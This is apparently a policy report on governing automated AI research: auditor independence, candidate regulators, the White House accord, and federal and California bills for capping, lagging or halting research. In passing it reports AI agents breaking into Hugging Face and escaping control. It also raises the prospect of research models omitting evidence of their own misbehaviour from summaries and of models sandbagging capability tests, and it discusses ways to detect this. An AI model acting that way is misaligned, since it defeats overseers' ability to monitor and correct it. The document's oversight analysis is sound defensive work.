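Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, so that someone could qualify to audit security without being an expert in alignment. Organisations that lack a skill could subcontract or form consortia. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. That could pay for a lot of training, but new recruits will take time to gain experience.

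Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Gyges points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. But former employees of frontier companies know best where to look for problems. A reasonable compromise would let them audit companies they had never worked for, and require all auditors to disclose personal ties and give up any shares.

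### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and the risk is greater if the company can choose among auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum would prohibit payment that depends on the findings and rule out evaluators with other significant business with frontier companies. The second condition could be a problem for Accenture, one of OpenAI's four assessors, which helps businesses adopt AI and so benefits when they buy it. There is a similar doubt about Goodfire, another of the four. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

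Donations avoid this dependence, and METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic. But donors can change their priorities, and a law that requires permanent oversight of every large developer needs permanent funding. A better arrangement, based on the nuclear and banking systems, would be for companies to pay a fee to a public body that hires and assigns the evaluators. If AB 1's evaluators were paid this way, a company would have no direct financial hold over them.

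Auditors also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards.

Evaluators can be captured, meaning that they come to see things as the company does, even when their funding creates no conflict of interest. Those who spend years in the same office make friends there, and some will hope for a job. Rotating evaluators helps, as it does at nuclear plants, though a new one may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants each company to host several organisations that can publish their disagreements. A company would find it harder to win over all of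 them, and readers could see where the evidence was open to dispute.

### Redactions and leaks

The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a few purposes, such as protecting intellectual property, privacy and security, and would put a time limit on the redaction process. Evaluators could also speak to the company's board without going through managers. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to boards and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary. A law could require that regulators always receive the full report. Companies would then gain little by redacting an embarrassing finding, because regulators with the power to act on it would still see it.

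Each evaluator is also another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Companies can reduce this risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few evaluators, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Evaluators rarely need to copy a model's weights, because they can query the model through a controlled interface. Giving evaluators company laptops keeps the data within the company's security systems, but it could also let the company see what they are looking at.

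Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. For automated research, this works only if the auditor can trust the AI. If the developer's own research model writes the summaries, the model could leave out evidence of its misbehaviour. The auditor should therefore choose or test the model that writes the summaries and check some of them against the originals.

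### Findings that arrive after the next model

Even frequent audits can be out of date by the time they are published. The example developer could train about 20 small research models between evaluations if they took place every four months, as proposed in Massachusetts. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will also last four months. If the company then took six weeks to review the report for redactions, seven more models could follow before anyone outside read it.

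Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. For instance, a finding that the example developer's monitors work might lapse when the developer starts using a much more capable research model. Auditors would regularly review things that change slowly, such as management. They would also start a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes from day to day.

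An expired finding would put pressure on a developer only if it had consequences. A rule could bar the developer from giving its research agents wider permissions until an evaluator renewed the finding. It could also require evaluators to tell the board and the regulator about a serious problem on the day they found it, and let them publish the full evidence later. Evaluators would sometimes raise false alarms under such a rule, so the developer would need a quick way to answer them.

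## Choosing the body that oversees automated AI research

When an embedded evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring doesn't work, someone needs the authority to order the developer to fix it. IFP concludes that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated research, advise political leaders on it or coordinate a response. Several existing bodies could be expanded to take on this role, and bills in Congress and California would create new powers or offices.

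### What the job requires

An overseer needs expertise, access, legal power, speed, independence and accountability. Its staff must understand frontier training well enough to notice when a company's explanation makes no sense. They need access to the company's logs, researchers and unreleased models. The overseer also needs the legal power to demand information, order a company to change what it is doing and punish a refusal.

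Speed matters more in overseeing automated AI research than in most regulation. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face six days after their activity caused an outage, so an agency that took a month to arrange an inspection would have missed the whole incident. The overseer should be independent of the companies and of politicians who might want to help or punish one of them. It should also be accountable to courts that can overturn its orders and to legislators who can question its officials.

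Some of these requirements conflict. If an official can stop a training run within an hour, the hearing has to come afterwards. Hiring people from frontier companies brings in expertise but makes the body less independent.

### What existing bodies can order today

| Body | What it can order | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | Technical staff | No law establishes it |
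| White House task force | Nothing; companies have made it promises | Senior officials can act fast | No legal powers, and close to the president |
| California's emergency services office | Incident reports and risk summaries | The state can sue over violations | Little experience with AI |
| New York's financial services department | The same from January 2027, plus extra reports by rule | Long experience of examining banks | A new office with no record on AI |
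| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, corrective measures and withdrawal from the European market | Broad legal powers | Weak hold on models that nobody sells |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | Technical staff | No power to demand a model |

CAISI exists only because a Commerce Secretary created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could close it. Shortly before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, describes these reviews as voluntary, but companies may have less choice in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.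 A company that depends on the government for contracts and export permits has good reason to wait for its approval, even if no statute requires it to.

The EU AI Office has the broadest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its last resort is to take a model off the European market, which would not affect a developer that uses the model only for research in California.

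The UK institute's experience shows that testing carries its own risks. IFP notes that the institute reported a cybersecurity incident similar to OpenAI's, though less involved. Any overseer that runs dangerous models will need the same containment it requires of companies.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though later accounts list SpaceX in place of xAI. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but does not change the government's authority over the companies.

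The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved.

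The accord covers training, so unlike many release-based rules, it can apply to a model that never leaves the company. Mascellino lists the risks it names as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems. Automated research is not on that list, so a company could satisfy the accord without examining how it uses AI to build successors.

The White House has a task force for this work, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs all took up their current roles in 2025: Emil Michael as head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, as head of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson as chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Michael Kratsios,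 the head of the White House science office, also attended the meeting that set the deadlines below.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Automated research would fit best under control and accountability.

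The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published these:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that keeps watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
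| A meeting of independent directors to review compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are voluntary, and the accord provides no penalties or remedies if a company breaks them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that publicly broke its word might still face a suit for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI. Stan points out that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor access in the spring and still have met the deadline.

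The accord does have one advantage over every bill in Congress, because six rival companies have already agreed to its four layers. The first deadlines fall only three months after they signed. The accord also states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, so legislators could use it as a draft the companies have already accepted.

### Building up CAISI

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, and thinks that managing a response to automated research would probably take much more. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

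CAISI's $84 million budget is small compared with the spending of the companies it would be watching. The example developer spends that much on research in about five days. The budget comes to about $457,000 for each of 184 people, which would have to cover computing, offices and travel as well as pay. The developer spends $1 million on each of its researchers, so CAISI could not compete on salary and would have to attract people in other ways.

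IFP cares more about CAISI's autonomy than its size. CAISI's leaders would have a direct line to a cabinet-level or senior White House official. Its staff would work inside frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal deployments. CAISI would also organise outside evaluators, advise on export controls and sign contracts with companies to support urgent safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for alignment teams.

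These roles are hard to combine. Companies may speak more openly to a partner than to an inspector, but an agency that funds a company's safety team has a reason to go easy on it. The plan also gives CAISI no power to issue orders. That fits IFP's wish to avoid a regulatory system that somebody could misuse, but it leaves CAISI dependent on the companies' cooperation.

A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. How much CAISI learned would depend on whether it could demand the companies' data.

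The Energy Department could oversee automated AI research instead of CAISI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, would set up a testing programme there. The department's national laboratories already have secure supercomputers and staff with security clearances, both of which CAISI would have to acquire or borrow. But the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, runs export controls and the government's main semiconductor office, and IFP argues that this makes it the natural lead.

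### Three designs for a federal regulator

By early December 2026, Congress had three substantial proposals before it. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing, who decides what is safe enough, and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

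| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Form | Bill, announced 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised version of a July bill |
| Who tests | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verifiers |
| What a model must satisfy | The regulator, which grants a licence | Binding government standards | No binding federal safety standard |
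| If the regulator does nothing | The model stays unreleased | The company must still meet the standards | The company may go ahead |

**Licences.** Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before it released an advanced model. The company would have to show that the model is safe, so an understaffed regulator would delay releases instead of letting them through. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a design with the opposite effect, in which CAISI must evaluate each model but can't block it, and the company may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. That check depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

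A release licence leaves a serious gap because it doesn't cover automated research using unreleased models. The example developer would need approval to sell its flagship model, but could use 20,000 copies of an unreleased model to develop its next one without approval. Legislators could close the gap by also requiring approval before a model starts doing AI research.

**Government standards.** The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what automated research needs, because government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model's release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI require human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three proposals. It was also the only one with sponsors from both parties.

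The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and sets no binding safety standards of its own. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license the verifiers, receive incident reports and write rules. It would also require the largest developers to retain a verifier that can access unredacted material at any time.

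The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is the hardest judgement in the system, and the bill gives it to a private firm that the developer hires. The July version includes licensing and a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence to limit this conflict of interest.

The same version relies on private firms, but it also gives the Commerce Secretary a strong emergency power. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with new findings. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, more than half of the example developer's daily research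 spending. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

The emergency power still wouldn't reach the developer's small research model, because the July bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. A developer must retain a verifier only if its revenue has exceeded $5 billion over three years and it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The example developer easily meets the spending test, but it wouldn't need a verifier if it sold almost nothing.

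### State or federal authority

Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the state could supervise them without waiting for Congress. Its emergency services office can currently only receive reports, but AB 1 would make it a regulator. Newsweek reports that the office could then order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

An office that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes is good at acting quickly but has little reason to employ AI researchers. AB 1 also proposes a state centre, which could supply the missing expertise if the state staffed it with people who had trained or tested frontier models. California has considered a dedicated body before. SB 1047, which never became law, would have created a Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a document prepared for state legislators.

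A federal law could remove these powers before anyone used them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte released as a discussion draft in June 2026, is narrower and would override only state laws on AI model development, for three years.

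In exchange, the draft would write CAISI into federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that CAISI's director would license and oversee private verifiers. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (2026). CAISI itself could not stop a model. If a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

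Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups also objected, and that one argued the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

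The case for a single federal regulator is still reasonable. The regulator could use intelligence that states never receive, and companies would not face contradictory orders from the federal government, California and New York. But three years is a long time to suspend state laws in this field, and states are the only backup if the federal office is underfunded, captured or unwilling to act.

Federal proposals have since become more favourable to state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, and Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". The July bill also included a useful compromise that would have let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal penalties.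 If the federal government ignored a violation, a state could then act without writing its own technical rules.

### Does anyone know enough to write the standards?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that officials could now design good safety standards for automated research. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in early 2026 in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that a committee of bureaucrats would probably make companies' safety practices worse. Advanced AI will also change which safeguards are possible and which are desirable, so rules written today could soon be obsolete.

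Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken SB 53 by departing from its own safety policy. No trusted institution could settle the matter, so people argued about it online. To address this, Ball proposes private verification under federal oversight, so that the public does not have to trust companies blindly. The proposal is modelled on financial auditing, in which a private non-profit body writes the accounting standards, a federal agency oversees that body, and private firms check the accounts. Ball estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a listed company's revenue.

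Ball acknowledges that verification could cost too much for new companies, that verifiers could join the industry in lobbying against newcomers, and that the checks could become a box-ticking exercise. Ball also discloses interests in the field, including unpaid advice to an AI verification institute and a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

The Washington Examiner article reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that CAISI could not simply run an agreed set of tests because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. But private verifiers would face the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

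In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of states' powers. The groups argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

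Ball's argument is persuasive against standards that define how safe a model must be, because nobody knows how to measure that reliably. It is weaker against procedural rules, because officials don't need a theory of alignment to require a tested halt system, logs that no agent can alter, or a named person who approves each successor. Ball also wrote before the summer's escapes, which made it harder to defend leaving these details to the companies.

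The FRONTIER Act best meets Ball's objection because it lets verifiers and companies develop methods without a federal standard. The SAFE AI Act is the most vulnerable to it, though its regulator could start with procedural rules and add limits on risk as measurement improves. The MONITOR Act also faces the objection, since an official who grants or refuses a licence has to apply some standard, written or not.

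### What if the government has a favourite?

A regulator that can block models can also help one company by rejecting or delaying its rivals' models. If it approved one company's model in a week and took three months over another's, the first company could win most of the customers before the second could release its own.

Licensing carries the greatest risk of this because every release needs approval. An informal system may be worse, however, because a company that holds back a model when the White House is unhappy has no decision to appeal, whereas a company that loses a licence under a statute can ask a court whether the regulator followed the law.

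The July FRONTIER bill gives the most detailed protection. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the reasons for an emergency order and the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. The bill would also prevent other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds, so a president could not avoid these safeguards by using a different agency. A licensing law could include most of these safeguards, along with fixed deadlines and published criteria.

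Companies can also try to influence the law. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the bill would let courts halt a model for 45 days. Judges are more independent than an agency under a political appointee, but they have less technical knowledge and can act only after someone brings them a case. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft serves Anthropic's business interests and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

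Private verifiers spread power more widely, but they could still favour the large developers that pay them. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by using government evaluators, but this gives one department detailed knowledge of every company's research. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the official who blocks a model had to publish the reasons, with trade secrets removed.

### Powers that arrive too late

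Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress enacted it on 1 July 2027, they would start in January 2029. In those 18 months, the example developer could train about 90 small research models, one every six days.

Even that date may be optimistic. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats, who lead all three efforts, to take control of Congress in January. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, and Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

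Some delay is hard to avoid because a new regulator has to hire people, consult the public and write rules that will survive a lawsuit. The July FRONTIER bill would have given the Under Secretary 180 days for its three most important sets of rules. That is much faster, but rushed rules are more likely to contain the mistakes that Ball fears.

Legislators don't have to start every power on the same day. The SAFE AI Act gives the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately. It could grant access just as early, so that government evaluators entered companies within weeks and spent the remaining months learning what the standards should require. Without that access, the halting powers would be of limited use, because the Secretary would have to rely on the company to report the emergency.

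California might move faster than Congress. Sneha Revanur, who leads the advocacy group Encode AI Action, told followers that the state "seems ready to act in months", Newsweek reports. Encode AI sponsors both of the new bills, so her prediction is partly a campaigner's hope. Even so, a state law could cover most frontier companies while Congress is still debating.

### Keeping oversight out of the spy agencies

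The director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force. This makes some sense because intelligence agencies know how to guard secrets and can judge whether a foreign state is trying to steal a model. They can also respond quickly to technical news. In early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards.

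But an agency that breaks into foreign computers has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. It may prefer to keep a dangerous capability secret and use it, even when the public would be safer if somebody fixed the weakness that the capability exploits. Officials could also classify what they learn about automated research, which would keep it from most of Congress, state regulators and independent scientists, so few people could notice if the officials made a mistake.

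IFP's plan deals with this better than the task force does. It would make the Commerce Department the lead on frontier AI and CAISI the government's centre of expertise. The National Security Agency would help companies protect their systems, while intelligence agencies would focus on foreign AI programmes and spies targeting American companies. CAISI could then use these agencies' knowledge without giving them control of domestic oversight.

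All three December proposals also put the regulator in Commerce, but that alone doesn't guarantee openness. The July FRONTIER bill would go further by requiring large developers to publish redacted audit reports and send them to the federal attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in. A security agency could still ask the Commerce Department to withhold a finding, but it would be much harder to suppress one that several state governments already had.

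## Limiting the pace of automated research and ordering a halt

A regulator can learn that a company's research is advancing faster than its safeguards but have no lawful way to slow it. Pacing would provide one. It means any deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI capabilities, or the automated research that produces them, may advance. Some forms only attach conditions to the research, while others stop it completely.

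### Calls for pacing from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to IFP, the request rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim but thinks the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. The signatories' warning carries weight because they know the research first-hand. But they asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so the letter doesn't amount to support for any particular bill.

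IFP reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have suggested they would support managing the pace. Amodei wrote a two-part essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Lifland and colleagues note that the second part uses the term "waiting period" for a delay before a company puts a new model to work on AI research. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has also called for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research.

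Companies could slow down without a law, but each fears that its rivals would not. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch of California's SB 27, said that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind". A law that bound every American developer would remove the fear of falling behind American rivals, but not Chinese ones.

### Seven tools, from mildest to most severe

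| Tool | What it limits | What an enforcer would have to measure | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for continuing | Research without adequate safeguards | The level of risk, or whether the safeguards work | Optimistic risk estimates |
| Minimum safety spending | Resources left for other research | Computing power spent on safety | Calling other research "safety" |
| Research compute cap | Share of computing power used for frontier research | Total computing power and the purpose of each job | Mislabelled jobs |
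| Deployment lag | Use of new models as AI researchers | Each model's age and what it works on | Research by small models or outside firms |
| Limit on capability growth | Improvement from one model to the next | Test scores of unreleased models | Models that underperform on purpose |
| Emergency halt | A particular model or training run | Whether the danger is real and the work has stopped | Preparing before the order arrives |
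| Moratorium | A whole kind of research | Whether a project fits the legal definition | Keeping a person nominally in charge |

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group to which Lifland belongs, describes how several of these tools might work. Under its preferred long-term system, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A company could continue as long as its risk stayed below a limit, such as 1% a month.

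That limit is loose. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months (1 − 0.97^17). The AI Futures Project calls this level of risk enormously high and contrasts it with the US aviation rule that a catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. But it thinks it might be hard to keep the risk down to even 1% a month while research is accelerating.

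A risk limit would reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, which a uniform slowdown would not. But nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to tell 1% from 3%. A regulator could more easily enforce conditions with a visible result, such as passing a halt drill.

Regulators can set a minimum for safety spending without estimating risk, but they have to define safety research. Most projects mix safety with capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of any work they count towards the minimum. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be paying for research that all its competitors could use. But companies would be reluctant to use their best production code in published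 experiments, so the safety work could become less relevant to their real systems. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5% of computing power, allowing some redactions, and raising the minimum to perhaps 25% once the rules work.

The same proposal would reserve 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for research on capabilities. The example developer now uses 60% for capabilities research, so it would have to cut this research to a twelfth of its present size. It would also need twice as much paid customer use to fill the 70%. The AI Futures Project would ban training on customers' data and buying AI-generated data from a contractor, which the company could otherwise use to try to recover the lost research.

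### What SB 27 would do

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a cap with a lag. From 1 April 2027, a very large frontier developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running research agents.

The lag would start on the day a model's weights last changed. During the lag, the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its training methods or model designs. Because any change to the weights would restart the lag, a company that updates its best model every week would have to set aside a frozen copy for research.

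From July 2027, a California bill would give the state's Office of Emergency Services wider powers, allowing it to delay or restrict the internal use of new models and require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing limits on how fast capabilities advance, and even absolute limits on capabilities. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the office could intervene if AI advanced fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

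Only the state's attorney general could enforce the bill. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. The bill includes no criminal penalties.

Legislators have left the three most important numbers blank: the size of the cap, the length of the lag and the percentage of revenue. A $1 million fine is about 6% of the example developer's daily research spending, so the developer might treat it as a cost of doing business. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 1% fine would be $100 million a day, which its board could not ignore.

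SB 27's April start date is ambitious. The legislature's session begins in earnest on 4 January, and a California law normally takes effect the January after it passes. To start in April, the bill would need a two-thirds vote in each house as an urgent measure, then the signature of the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Becerra supports new AI measures, but he may not sign this one.

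### How a cap and a lag would affect one company

If legislators set the cap at 40%, the example developer would have to cut research from 60% of its computing power to 40%, a reduction of one-third. Its research would slow by less than that, because research also depends on people and AI agents. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the cut would lower total input by about 24% (1 − (2/3)^(2/3)).

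The effect of a percentage cap would also wear off, because research could grow along with the developer's total computing power. Once the total had grown by half, 40% of it would equal everything the developer uses for research today. If the total doubled every year, that would take seven months. A regulator could prevent this by regularly lowering the percentage or by capping the absolute amount of computing power.

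Suppose the developer finishes a new model every two months, and each one makes research 1.3 times faster than the last. Under a four-month lag, the newest model the developer could use for research would be two generations old, so research would run about 1.7 times slower than with its latest model (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). The table shows how this figure changes with other assumptions.

| A new model arrives every | Each speeds up research 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
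|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 times slower | 1.3 times slower | 1.5 times slower |
| 2 months | 1.2 times slower | 1.7 times slower | 2.3 times slower |
| 1 month | 1.5 times slower | 2.9 times slower | 5.1 times slower |

A lag therefore slows research only slightly if AI is barely speeding it up, and a great deal if research is accelerating quickly. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt an intelligence explosion could accept a lag for this reason. Its own August proposal was for a lag of nine months. A lag would also let customers use a model before the developer's own research agents did, giving outsiders some time to find its faults.

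If the cap and the lag worked independently, research would run about 2.2 times slower, so a year would bring about as much progress as five and a half months of unrestricted research. This estimate assumes that research speed is proportional to input, that each model's 1.3-fold gain applies to all of the research, and that the company finds no way around the rules. It probably overstates the effect, because slower research would produce fewer new models and four months would come to cover fewer than two generations. Lifland and colleagues think that, "quite optimistically", SB 27 might gain a year or so.

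### What supporters and doubters say about SB 27

Lifland and colleagues support the bill because the two mechanisms complement each other. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag matters most after AI has taken over the research. They want the extra time to do safety research, set up protections against the concentration of power, and reach a more durable federal or international arrangement.

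They still worry that it would do too little and come too late. For an AI system that outperforms the best human researchers, one member of the group gives a median date of May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and the others' medians fall later that year. These are personal forecasts from people who expect unusually fast progress, but if the forecasts are right, a bill delayed by a year would take effect after the period it was written to cover.

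The bill's enforcement is also weak. For the first 18 months, the state would rely only on companies' monthly reports, with no independent checks. A company with several types of chip could lower its reported research share by choosing which chips to use for which work. It could also relabel its work. The example developer could get halfway from 60% to 40% by relabeling a sixth of its research as risk mitigation.

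The lag would not cover smaller models or research by outside start-ups, and the start-ups' computing power would not count towards the developer's cap. The lag's wording is also vague. If an engineer asks a new model to explain an error message and then repairs the training code, the state and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the model helped to "materially improve" a training process.

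Few people in the industry have publicly opposed the bill so far. Mowshowitz reports that several OpenAI employees and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind welcomed it. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had mixed feelings and worried specifically about capping a fraction of computing power. These reactions were posted online in the first day or so, before company lobbyists had responded.

Percentage caps are questionable because they fall unevenly on companies that do the same amount of research. Suppose a competitor has twice the example developer's computing power and uses the same absolute amount for research. Research makes up only 30% of the competitor's total, so a 40% cap would not affect it, while the example developer would have to cut its research by a third. The cap would therefore favour companies with large customer businesses over those that mostly do research, whereas a lag would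 treat both alike.

Mowshowitz expects some critics to say that the bill serves the leading laboratories, but replies that it restricts only them. A year ago, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. That danger remains, but Mowshowitz now considers it worth accepting because fully automated research could be less than a year away.

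### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, would let CAISI limit the growth of AI capabilities directly. Such a limit is closer to what worries people than a limit on chips, and a company could not evade it by training more efficiently.

The main difficulty in limiting the pace of automated research is measuring it. Suppose a rule barred models from improving more than twice as fast as they did before October 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so even after METR's eleven weeks inside the company, nobody could have said for certain whether Anthropic had broken the rule.

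Companies would also have a reason to make their models underperform on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training a model further on research tasks, to reveal its full ability, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also proposes keeping some of the tests secret.

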